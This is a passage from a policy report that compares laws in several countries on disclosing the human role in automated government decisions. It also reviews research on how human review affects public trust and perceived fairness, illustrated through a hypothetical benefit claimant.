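These figures are poor, but they are not a compliance rate, because an agency with authority to automate decisions may never have done so. The OAIC did not ask the agencies whether they had. It looked for outside evidence, such as news articles and independent reviews, and identified two of the 19 non-disclosing agencies as likely users. It found no evidence of use at the other 17. The share of users that disclosed their use could therefore be anywhere from four of 23, if all 17 automate decisions, to four of six, if none does.

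The review also set a low standard. The OAIC checked whether a member of the public could find out, with fairly simple searches, that an agency used automation, but not whether they could find out what the agency's officials did. It recommended that agencies go somewhat further by publishing lists of the decisions they automate, easily understood examples, and any policies on when and how they use software for decisions and recommendations. An agency could follow all of these recommendations without publishing how often its reviewers change a result.

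The freedom of information rules have two features that the new privacy duty lacks or has only in a weaker form. First, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule or practice if knowing about that rule or practice would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. Suppose Ana's agency has an unpublished practice of deciding claims on the payroll total and ignoring uploaded payslips. If she had known, she could have asked her employer to report the $300 separately, so she could at least argue that the refusal should not stand. Second, the OAIC says an agency may sometimes also have to publish the data behind a system, so that people can see which information is and isn't taken into account.

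OAIC's *Part 13 FOI Guidelines Information Publication Scheme* also requires an agency to keep its entry "accurate, up-to-date and complete". This duty is most demanding for the agencies that volunteered the most information. An agency that had published "our officers check every payslip" would have to correct that sentence once the officers stopped, while one that had published only "we use software to assess claims" would have nothing to correct.

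Ana can also ask for information herself. The 1977 statute on judicial review lets many people obtain written reasons for a decision, with the findings of fact and the evidence behind them. The reasons for her refusal might include the $1,400 figure and its source, which would be enough for her to spot the mistake. They wouldn't necessarily show whether the official had checked the figure or merely adopted it. A freedom of information request for the case file's access log might show this indirectly, if the agency keeps such a log and Ana knows to ask for it.

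### Statements about AI

Australian agencies must also publish AI transparency statements under a policy of the federal Digital Transformation Agency. The statements are a rare source on what agencies choose to say about human involvement. The industry department says it doesn't use AI to make decisions affecting people or organisations "without human oversight", according to *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, a page on APS AI Tracker, which follows changes in these statements. That phrase could describe an official who reworks every file or one who only approves a list.

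Departments differ in when they promise to revise their statements. The industry department promises a review at least once a year and an update when its use of AI changes. In a collection by ANU Cybernetics, the agriculture department promises an update when it significantly changes its approach to AI or when any new factor materially affects the statement's accuracy. If reviewers stopped reading files, the industry department could say that its use of AI had not changed. The agriculture department's promise would cover the change if its statement had described the reviewing.

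The regulator previously told the public that it did not use AI for any of its functions. APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* records that on 23 October 2026 it replaced that statement with a list of uses, including case management and advice to the public, and a commitment not to use AI tools to make statutory or administrative decisions. The new statement was published with "XXXXX" in place of the date of its last update.

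All these statements are also of limited use to someone like Ana because they deal with AI, while most automated decision-making in the federal government applies fairly simple rules. An agency could describe its AI completely and accurately without ever mentioning the program that compares her pay with $1,200.

### Proposals for fuller notices

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the Attorney-General's Department asked the public what a general framework for automated decisions should contain. It received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions. Its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, lists among the key themes that notifications should refer to the extent of automation, but doesn't give the number of people who raised this.

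A notice of that kind would improve on the new privacy rule because it would reach Ana personally and cover how much the software did. It might read: "A computer program calculated your income and proposed this refusal. An officer approved it." She would then know there was a calculation and might ask to see it. She still wouldn't know whether the officer had opened her payslip, because a notice about the extent of automation leaves her to infer the officer's part from what the software did.

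The consultation is weak evidence of how many people want such notices, because its survey had only 20 respondents, all volunteers. Thirteen already knew that agencies used automated systems for decisions, and none wanted looser rules for software than for humans. The OAIC reports from its own research that 89% of Australians think they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information. That finding covers the use of software but not the human role in the decision.

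The government has since promised a framework without publishing its contents. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues announced that the Attorney-General would lead work to "better regulate" automated decision-making in federal agencies, and noted the importance of fair, accurate and transparent decisions. The ministers gave no date for legislation and did not mention individual notices. Pollock (2026) reported the announcement on 21 July in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, points out that the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended such regulation in July 2023.

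A second round of privacy reform looks unlikely to fill the gap. The *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*, an exposure draft from the Attorney-General's Department (2026), has six schedules covering core definitions, the handling of personal information, data security, access and erasure, research, and companies that process data for others. None of the schedule headings refers to automated decisions.

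On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill partly in response to an aged care tool whose results assessors could not override. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to be transparent about where they use automated decision-making, require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out two of the Royal Commission's recommendations, for a legal framework and a body to monitor automation in government.

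The bill grew out of a March policy paper, *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026). The paper proposed a mandatory framework with transparency rules that would let Australians understand decisions that affect them, and compliance requirements that depend on risk. Chaney surveyed just over 760 constituents, and more than 80% were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them. They all came from her own electorate, so the figure is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

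Even if agencies disclosed where they use automation, Ana would still be uncertain about her own case. The bill's human override requirement might help her more than its transparency rules, because it concerns what an official can do about a wrong result. But this is a private member's bill, so it needs support well beyond its sponsor to pass.

Some states ask for more than the federal rules but less than Western Australia. *Public transparency when using AI and automated systems* (2025), a March presentation by Victoria's information commissioner (OVIC), sets out minimum expectations for the state's public bodies. They should tell people at the time when an AI system is dealing with them directly. If a system affects people, they should disclose that they use it, what it is for and broadly how it works. This applies even to a system that only produces a summary or recommendation at an earlier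 step, if the organisation relies on that output in the final decision. The expectations do not include telling people what a human does with the system's output.

### France and Finland

French law uses all three channels. Under the code that governs relations between the public and the administration, an agency that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must say so in the decision, state the purpose of the processing there, and tell the person that she can ask for more information. Agencies with at least 50 staff must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms online.

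If she does ask, the agency must tell her in intelligible form:

- the degree and manner in which the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to her situation;
- the operations it carried out.

For Ana, the most useful item is probably the data and their source. She would learn that the software took $1,400 from a payroll feed and see that nothing had subtracted the $300. From the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution, she would learn whether it had decided, proposed or only calculated, which is close to what the Australian consultation asked for. The requirement applies to assisted decisions as well as fully automated ones.

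The French rule requires agencies to describe the algorithm's part in a decision. An agency could reply in good faith that the software proposed a refusal and an official decided, because the agency designed the procedure that way. But if the official approved the refusal without reading the file, the software in effect made the decision. The agency could report that only if it knew the official hadn't read the file.

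French law also imposes a penalty that Australian law doesn't. Since July 2020, a decision made solely by automated processing is void if it doesn't include the required statement. The penalty doesn't apply when an official is involved, so an agency again risks less if an official signs the decision.

In Finland, amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act that took effect in May 2023 allow software to decide a matter only if nothing in it calls for case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The agency must state in the decision that it was made automatically, and the person affected can have a human reconsider it.

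This gives Finnish agencies one less reason to have officials sign decisions they haven't read. An agency with a simple income rule can openly let software apply it, and doesn't need to pay someone to press "approve". But the notice only separates automatic decisions from human ones, so a letter about a matter that an official partly assessed could carry the same wording as one about a matter that nobody looked at. An agency that still had an official sign unread refusals would presumably send them as ordinary decisions, without the notice.

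Individual notices are easier to keep up to date than register entries, because an agency issues a new letter with each decision, while a register entry from 2023 can still be online in 2026. If a Finnish agency moves a type of claim from officials to software, the letters have to change with the first automated decision. Template wording can still become outdated if the agency changes only how officials work, but the recipient has a reason to check whether the letter is true in her case.

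### Canada's directive and Britain's register

Canada's federal rules are set out in the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, even if the software only applies simple rules. An agency must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels according to its likely effects. Agencies must disclose more about systems at higher levels, and a human must make the final decision at the top two.

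The directive requires agencies to publish information for the general public and to explain decisions to individuals. Depending on the level, the agency must tell people before a decision that software will play a part, and give them a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision, including the system's role. For Ana, this explanation would resemble the French answer about degree and manner. It would also have the same weakness if the agency described how the process was designed to work rather than what happened in her case.

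Canada is stricter about changes. An agency must review its published assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The questionnaire covers whether the system only assists a decision-maker or replaces a decision that a human would otherwise make, so removing the official would change an answer. If officials gradually read less carefully, the system's functionality and scope would stay the same, so that decline would not trigger a review. A scheduled review might catch it if the person filling in the form checks for it.

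The UK has two disclosure rules that work quite differently. One, in Article 22C, requires individual notice for automated decisions. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* lists this notice among the mandatory safeguards.

Applied properly, this rule would expose a refusal that was signed but not read, because Ana should still receive the notice. But the agency is the first to decide whether its reviewers were meaningfully involved. If it wrongly believes they were, Ana gets no notice and has little reason to suspect the mistake. The rule would work best for an agency that already knew its reviews weren't meaningful, and such an agency would be more likely to fix or drop them.

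The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers more of the human role. It is a template for public records of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use, and the government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. A department has to describe how the tool fits into the decision process, what information it gives the official, what decisions and reviews humans carry out, what training they receive and how people can appeal. These fields capture the distinction between the level and the nature of human involvement better than any of the notices sent to individuals. If a department honestly described the information the tool provides, it would look odd that an official had two buttons but no payslip.

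Departments have been slow to publish records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 had been published by January 2025. A record also describes the intended process for everyone, so it could state that caseworkers review each recommendation without showing that a caseworker skipped the review in a particular case. The standard is government policy, not an Act of Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones tried to give such rules a statutory basis with the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, a private member's bill from the 2024–26 session that would require impact assessments and transparency standards for public authorities.

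### The European Union and the United States

Hogan Lovells reports that the Court of Justice strengthened the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court required a genuine explanation of the logic and the result, and ruled that a complex description of an algorithm is not concise and comprehensible enough. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. The ruling and the guidance help Ana only if the decision to refuse her counts as solely automated.

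The EU AI Act has two relevant duties that also cover decisions an AI system only helps to make. Both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. If the resulting decision affects a person significantly and, in her view, adversely, Article 86 lets her ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

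Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes close to the French rule, and it still applies when an official signs the decision. But the Act covers only AI, and its definition generally excludes software that only follows rules its programmers wrote out. The income test in Ana's case follows fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't count as AI, though a model that scored her claim for fraud might.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on high-risk systems of this kind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone relying on either article has to check the amended timetable, not the one in the 2024 text.

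US federal policy has moved away from notifying individuals. In March 2024, White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when AI that could affect their rights contributed to an adverse decision about them. M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025, dropped that requirement. Agencies must still assess the impact of high-impact AI, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people affected a way to appeal, where appropriate. They also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

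A person who is denied a US federal benefit may still be entitled to reasons under the law governing that benefit or the constitutional guarantee of due process. But the AI policy itself provides for an appeal without the notice that might prompt her to use it. The policy also applies only to AI, so again it may not cover software that follows fixed rules.

### An unread file and a changed role

We can test what these rules would reveal in two situations. In the first, software proposes refusing Ana, and an official signs the refusal without opening her file. In the second, officials who used to check each proposal have gradually stopped doing so.

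None of the rules requires an agency to tell Ana directly that an official signed without reading. The British and European data protection rules come closest, but they depend on the agency classifying its own work correctly. In France, Canada and the EU, an explanation of the software's role might reveal this if an official answered from the records of her case rather than the manual.

The second situation is harder still, because most duties to update apply only when the software, the list of decisions or the formal process changes.

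| Rule | Who learns, and when | What the agency must describe | Would it reveal an unread file? | Must the agency update it when officials stop checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, privacy policy | Everyone, at any time | Kinds of decisions, sole or assisted | No | Probably not; yes if it removes the official |
| Australia, freedom of information publication | Everyone, at any time | Operational information | No, though a request for the access log might | Only if it has described the checking |
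| Western Australia | The person, by notice and on request | Use of automation and how it works | Perhaps, on request | No clear trigger, but each new notice should be accurate |
| France | The person, in the decision and on request; everyone, online | Use of an algorithm; on request, its degree and manner of contribution | Perhaps, on request | Each new answer should reflect actual practice |
| Finland | The person, in the decision | That the agency decided automatically | No, if the agency treats it as an official's decision | No; yes if it removes the official |
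| Canada | Everyone, before decisions; the person, by explanation | The system's part in the process | Perhaps, in the explanation | At a scheduled review, if the reviewer notices |
| UK, Article 22C | The person | That the decision was automated | Yes, if the agency classifies it correctly | Yes, because the notice becomes due |
| UK, transparency standard | Everyone, at any time | The tool and the human review around it | No, because it covers the general process | Yes in principle, to keep the record accurate |
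| EU, GDPR | The person, by notice and on request | Solely automated decisions and their logic | Yes, if the agency classifies it correctly | Yes, because the duty to inform arises |
| EU, AI Act | The person, by notice and on request | Use of high-risk AI; on request, its role | Perhaps, on request | Each new answer should reflect actual practice |
| US, M-25-21 | Everyone, in a yearly inventory | Uses of AI | No | No specific duty |

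## How knowing about the human role affects trust and perceived fairness

Suppose Ana's agency added the line "An officer reviewed your claim" to her refusal. She might trust the decision more, or think it fairer, whether or not the officer had opened her payslip. Researchers have tested many versions of that line on the public, nearly always with invented cases.

Naomi Aoki, of the University of Tokyo, ran an online experiment on nursing care plans that AI helps to prepare, testing whether people trust the AI more when told that humans remain in the decision loop. In a 2021 paper, Aoki concluded that public trust in AI depends in part on the assurance, quoted in the paper's title, that "humans are still in the decision loop". This assurance doesn't specify how much the humans contribute, so it could describe a care manager who rewrites half the plan or one who only prints and signs it.

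Other experiments have found similar results. In Germany, Starke and Lünich (2020) found that people considered AI decisions less legitimate than human ones, and more legitimate when AI supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that participants consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate. The German experiment concerned decisions by EU politicians, which are very different from decisions on benefit claims.

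In an online survey in Hungary, Orbán and Stefkovics (2025, *Trust in artificial intelligence*) randomly assigned 2,100 people to read about decisions made either with human involvement or with AI support. Those who read about human involvement found the decisions more trustworthy in medical diagnosis, hiring and transport, but not in financial investment. People who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had open personalities minded the AI less. The survey didn't cover government decisions, so it is weak evidence of how Hungarians would react to a refusal from a benefits office.

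### What people would give up for a human

Human involvement seems less important when people have to weigh it against other things. In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. Participants repeatedly chose between two options whose features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the chance that people chose an option.

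Each participant compared five pairs of systems for processing work visas and five pairs for residents' parking permits. Every system had both an administrator and an algorithm, and the algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision. In the parking task, some participants read about a council with little discretion, which issued permits according to location, and the others read about one with a lot of discretion, which issued them according to need and caring responsibilities.

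The table shows how much each change altered the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
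| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

A government that abolished visa appeals and instead had administrators make most of each decision would lose nine points of support and regain four. The three-point effect of human involvement for parking is only weakly significant, and the one-point effect could easily be chance. Accuracy and appeals changed participants' ratings of how fair each system was, but human involvement barely did.

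Where the council had a lot of discretion, people seemed to want only a little human involvement. A 25% human share added four points, again with weak significance, but larger shares added almost nothing. People may have worried that officials would play favourites when judging need, but the experiment didn't collect their reasons.

Horvath and colleagues also expected a human to make up for a system's faults, so that people would mind an inaccurate algorithm less if an administrator did most of the deciding. They found little evidence of this. Only one of their 66 estimates of how the human share of the decision changes the effect of another feature is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. In that one case, participants minded a £100 parking permit less when a human made most of the decision.

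The effect of human involvement varied between people. Among participants who would rather deal with an administrator than use an app, support for visa systems rose from 47% when humans had no share in the decision to 54% when they had the largest share. Keen app users were roughly indifferent to the human share. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference, although it did in Hungary.

The experiment varied the percentage of the decision made by a human but didn't specify what that human did. Someone who makes "75% of the decision" could be studying payslips or filling in forms. Even at the lowest setting, where the algorithm makes the whole decision, an administrator still "processes the application", which sounds a lot like signing off without checking. If participants gave that administrator some credit, the benefit of having a human involved at all could be larger than four points.

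### A signature or a reason

Participants in the conjoint experiment were choosing a system for everyone. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods put people in a position closer to Ana's by showing them refusal letters. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population on age, gender and education. Each read about three people whose requests were refused: an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate who applied for a master's course.

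Participants saw either letters with an official's signature or letters with no signature and an opening sentence stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, the five versions were:

- no reason at all;
- a "placebo", which stated only that the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations;
- the general rule, which mentions the capacity of the chosen centres;
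- the rule and a cause: the centres she chose have no place free;
- the rule and a counterfactual: she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

Participants then rated the fairness of the outcome and of the procedure on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. When the letter gave no reason, the automated version scored 0.58 points lower than the signed one. The gap was 0.17 points when the letter gave a cause specific to the case, and 0.21 points when it gave a counterfactual. The remaining gaps were no longer statistically significant in the asylum and university cases. In the daycare case, they shrank but remained.

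Giving a specific reason raised the automated letter's score by about 1.2 points and the signed letter's by 0.8. Combining these estimates, an automated refusal with a specific reason scored roughly 0.6 points higher than a signed refusal with no reason. An agency that wants people to feel fairly treated should probably prioritize giving a specific reason over adding a signature.

The reason would also help Ana more than a signature would, because she could spot the mistake from the income figure.

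But empty reasons also raised fairness ratings, by 0.3 to 0.4 points across the three cases. The mother, for example, could have assumed everything in the placebo she was given. In the university case, when an official had signed, the placebo raised ratings about as much as the specific reasons did. An agency could therefore improve its ratings with a sentence that doesn't help anyone check the decision.

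Henning and Langenbach used the signature to show that a human made the decision, and participants had no reason to doubt that. Ana's rubber-stamped refusal would look the same. One kind of letter had a signature and the other had a notice about automation, so the gap might reflect a liking for officials, a dislike of being told about software, or both. Finland's notices on automated decisions create much the same contrast.

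### A human who does very little

If people value the human contribution, a careful review should reassure them more than a cursory one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* compared four degrees of human involvement: full human discretion, machine predictions with high human control, machine predictions with low human control, and decisions by machine alone. The study used hypothetical cases of predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. According to Henning and Langenbach's summary, more human oversight of automated decisions can increase perceived fairness.

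*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, suggests that the amount of oversight may hardly matter to perceived fairness. In its two experiments, 7,651 participants judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Adding human review eliminated this gap "even when human scrutiny is minimal". The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

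This has at least two possible explanations. People may care mainly about authority and accept a decision as long as somebody could have rejected it. Or they may assume that a judge who looks at a recommendation thinks about it harder than the description implies. The second explanation might apply less to a benefits clerk with a queue of files than to a judge, so it's risky to apply the result directly to Ana's agency.

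If this finding does carry over, an agency that cared only about how fair its decisions seemed would have little reason to pay for 20-minute reviews instead of 20-second ones, because these participants found very light review as fair as a fully human decision. The UK regulator's draft guidance, however, would not accept a near-automatic approval as meaningful involvement.

A human's part in a decision can still matter to the person affected if that person can see it. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of experiments in economics, describes work by Bauer and Gill (2024) in which a human decision-maker overrode an algorithmic score that the affected person knew about. That person saw the override as a genuine act of kindness. Ana would therefore probably think better of the agency if it told her that a reviewer had turned her refusal into an approval. But in most reviewed cases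 there will be no override to disclose.

### What people want to know about the human

The experiments described so far measured reactions to information that researchers had chosen. In spring 2021 the UK government asked members of the public what they would want to know. The year before, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body, had found that 38% of the public didn't know that algorithms supported decisions using personal data, so it chose a method that gave people time to learn about the subject before giving their views.

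For *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), the research firm BritainThinks recruited 36 people, 32 of whom finished, to discuss algorithms in parking enforcement, police deployment and public sector recruitment over about three weeks. On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.5 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment.

Participants ranked nine kinds of information by importance. How the algorithm works and why the authority uses it ranked highest, and human oversight ranked seventh. This low ranking may not reflect weak demand for information about the human role, because the category was headed "who is responsible for the algorithm?" Somebody could rank that low and still care a lot about whether a human had read their application. The description of the algorithm, which ranked first, also included how the authority uses its result, which overlaps with what the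 official does.

Participants in the discussions wanted to know how and when humans took part. One asked, "When would they come in or would it be the algorithm throughout?" Those who discussed recruitment wanted to know where the algorithm's decision-making began and ended, and felt that information about human involvement would increase their trust.

The groups settled on two tiers of information. In cases with more at stake, the authority would tell those affected what the algorithm does, why it uses one, and whom to contact. All other information, including details of human oversight, would be available to anyone who looked for it. Most participants expected to look only if something went wrong. This arrangement doesn't suit someone like Ana, who doesn't know that something has gone wrong.

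More information did not always increase trust. Peter, a participant over 65, raised his trust score for the policing tool from 4 to 7. Anita, in her twenties or thirties, lowered hers from 7 to 5, partly because reading about the tool's risks worried her. The study had 32 participants, too few to show which reaction is more common, and BritainThinks warns against generalising from its figures.

Larger experiments also suggest that the content of a notice matters. In Belgium, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) gave people general information about ethical AI in government. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, this had little effect on trust, which depended more on people's privacy concerns and their existing trust in government or AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared human management of government tasks with several descriptions of AI management. Trust in government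 was higher when the description stressed the practical benefits of AI in routine tasks than when only humans managed the tasks. Three other descriptions drew attention to the problems of delegating to AI, and these lowered trust and increased people's sense of losing control.

Reassurances such as "we use AI responsibly" may therefore have very little effect, while a frank account of the risks may lower trust. Whether an agency should disclose the risks even if doing so lowers trust is a separate question.

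### Invented refusals and real ones

Participants in the German experiment rated short, hypothetical letters about a stranger and had no daycare place of their own at stake. Their ratings therefore can't show how much the human role matters to people affected by a real decision. Someone who depends on the supplement to pay rent may care much more about the refusal than about who made it. Or she may care more than the participants did about the human role, because she wants someone to talk to.

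The conjoint experiment also gave participants a table showing each system's accuracy, its cost and the right to appeal. Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that people dealing with a real agency may not have such complete information or look for it. Ana, for example, doesn't know whether the software is right 80% or 99% of the time. Without that figure, she might rely more on the official's name as a sign of quality, so the four-point effect could understate how much the name matters.

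A vignette also describes a single moment, while a claimant may deal with the same agency for years. She might believe for three years that officials read her claims, then learn from a newspaper that they spent 20 seconds on each. A single rating of a vignette can't show how she would react, or whether she would appeal, stop applying or comply with later decisions. Henning and Langenbach cite research linking perceived fairness to compliance, but they measured fairness, not compliance.

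The results also depend on who takes part in the studies. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Almost all the studies came from Western democracies, including 23 from the United States, and 11 dealt with criminal justice. They defined and measured fairness in many ways, so their effect sizes are hard to compare.

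Field experiments with real applicants are a useful check, although most concern jobs. Irlenbusch describes one by Avery and colleagues (2024) in technology recruitment, where telling candidates that AI would evaluate them raised the share of women who completed their applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women presumably expected less bias from the software. Keppeler (2024), however, found that candidates were less interested in public sector job offers after learning that AI had been used to identify them.

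Whether people prefer human involvement depends partly on which human they have in mind. The women students who once received smaller grants from Dutch officials, for example, might have preferred a computer to decide.

### Higher trust and deserved trust

None of these ratings measures whether the human review helped. Suppose the software at each of two offices wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, and reviewers catch 400 of those refusals at the first office and 20 at the second. If both offices write "An officer reviewed your claim" in their letters, readers have no reason to trust one more than the other, even though review at the second office offers almost no protection.

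Irlenbusch draws on work by Jacovi and colleagues (2021) to make this distinction. Trust is warranted if it is causally connected to how trustworthy the system is. On this view, people in the second office should trust the review less, and would if they had the relevant information. An experiment that only measures whether a sentence raises trust can't be used to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. The placebo reasons and the minimal judicial review both raised fairness ratings while giving people little or no added protection, which is some evidence that such ratings are a poor guide to how well people are protected.

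To find out whether human review also improves decisions, researchers need a task with right answers. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used such a task in a 2021 experiment. Their 292 participants, over half of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how well American teenagers had done in a maths test from nine facts about each. They could take a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it first.

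The first group chose the model 66% of the time. Being able to change the recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points and made people more confident in their predictions, but their average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. The increase in error was statistically significant.

These participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they were less likely to change those with the largest errors (60%) than those with smaller errors (64%). When they did change the worst recommendations, they made smaller corrections. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human failed as an "emergency brake". Even so, when asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may not have realised that human changes could reduce accuracy, or they may have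 thought oversight was worth the loss of accuracy.

The people who took up the software in this experiment were making predictions, so they resemble Ana's reviewer more than Ana. The experiment shows that officials may be more willing to use software they can overrule, but not that claimants would be more willing to accept the result.

The software's mistakes can also affect the human's judgment. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in a simulated public sector procedure with support from a supposed AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgments. A claimant reassured by the human's presence in such a case would be relying on someone the software had misled.

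Human review can still justify the trust people place in it. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no special expertise and saw only the facts the model had used. Irlenbusch describes a study of loan decisions by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which humans improved the results by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. But in Awuah and colleagues' (2026) study of teacher selection in Ghana, full automation did better than AI-assisted evaluators, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own ways of grading.

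Ana's reviewer could be in a better position, because the payslip contains a fact that the software never received and takes only a minute to read. Being told "An officer reviewed your claim" gives Ana a good reason to trust the result if reviewers routinely open payslips, but the experiments suggest that it may reassure her even if they don't.

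## Arguments for and against disclosing the human role

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist at McMaster University, because her job duties didn't match the work experience she had claimed. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the duties listed in the refusal letter were not hers. The letter described Adé, who has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, as "wiring and assembling control circuits", according to the Toronto Star story quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department's AI had invented those duties. Moving2Canada (2026) adds that the letter disclosed the use of generative AI to support processing and noted that a human officer had reviewed the case.

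Both sides of the disclosure argument can cite this letter. Adé could see the mistake because the department had listed the duties, and the line about AI gave her a likely explanation for it. Including the line about the officer was worse than leaving it out, because it implied that somebody had compared the duties with her application. Anyone who had done so would almost certainly have noticed the mistake.

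### What a claimant could do with the information

Suppose Ana's refusal reads, "Your income of $1,400 a fortnight is above the limit of $1,200." *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways such a decision can go wrong. The data about the person may be incomplete. The program may not reflect the law, for example because its developers counted repayments as income for everybody. Or the program's recommendation may be unclear and the official may misread it.

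Ana would need a different appeal in each of these cases, and the letter doesn't tell her which one applies. If an officer opened her payslip and decided that tool repayments count as income, sending it again won't help, and she needs to argue about the statute. If nobody opened it, sending it again with the $300 circled may be enough. Landau and colleagues call notice a prerequisite for contesting a decision, and want it detailed enough for people to know what they must present. Leslie describes a December 2023 roundtable in Britain at which many lawyers and campaigners spoke of clients who could not find out what role automation had played in their cases.

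It also matters whether anyone considered a person's circumstances, at least where the law requires it. Since 2022, Australian officials have had discretion not to cancel a job seeker's payment after repeated failures to meet requirements such as attending appointments. They must consider using that discretion even if the job seeker has no reasonable excuse, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. But the responsible departments did not update the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically. As a result, 964 people lost their payments without anyone considering their circumstances, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

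One of them might have been a father of three who kept missing appointments without a good excuse. His letter might have read, "We have cancelled your payment because you repeatedly failed to meet your requirements without a reasonable excuse." That would have been true, and he would have seen nothing to appeal. If the letter had added "No officer considered your family's circumstances", a welfare lawyer could quickly have recognised that the decision was unlawful.

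The department would not knowingly have sent that letter, but at first it seems not to have known that nobody was using the discretion. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that having to disclose information gives organisations an incentive to understand and validate how their systems decide. Someone drafting a sentence about the officer's role might have asked which officer performed it. But the department's quality checks missed that question, so a drafter could have missed it too.

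Responsibility is harder to assign when people aren't told what role a human played in a decision. If M. Novak, Assessment Officer, signs Ana's refusal but has no power to correct the income figure, a complaint about M. Novak unfairly blames her instead of whoever chose the payroll feed. The White House's *Notice and Explanation* describes an older American with disabilities who lost publicly funded home care, and whose lawyer couldn't work out why until a witness explained it at a court hearing. A letter identifying the system and the people answerable for it would have given the lawyer somewhere to start. *Contestability*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, asks agencies to make sure that a person can answer questions in court about an action taken by an AI system.

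People may also have a claim not to be misled, whatever they would do with the truth. If M. Novak's letter opens with "After carefully considering your circumstances", Ana may conclude that an expert has seen the $300 and that she must have misunderstood the rule, so she borrows money for the rent and doesn't appeal. The deception harms Ana, but it seems wrong even if she would have lost the appeal, because the agency has used a false statement to get her to accept its decision.

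### Who appears to decide, and who does

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be, two questions that people usually conflate. It counts a human as involved only if they have some meaningful influence over the particular case. The possible answers to the two questions give four combinations, illustrated here with Ana's claim.

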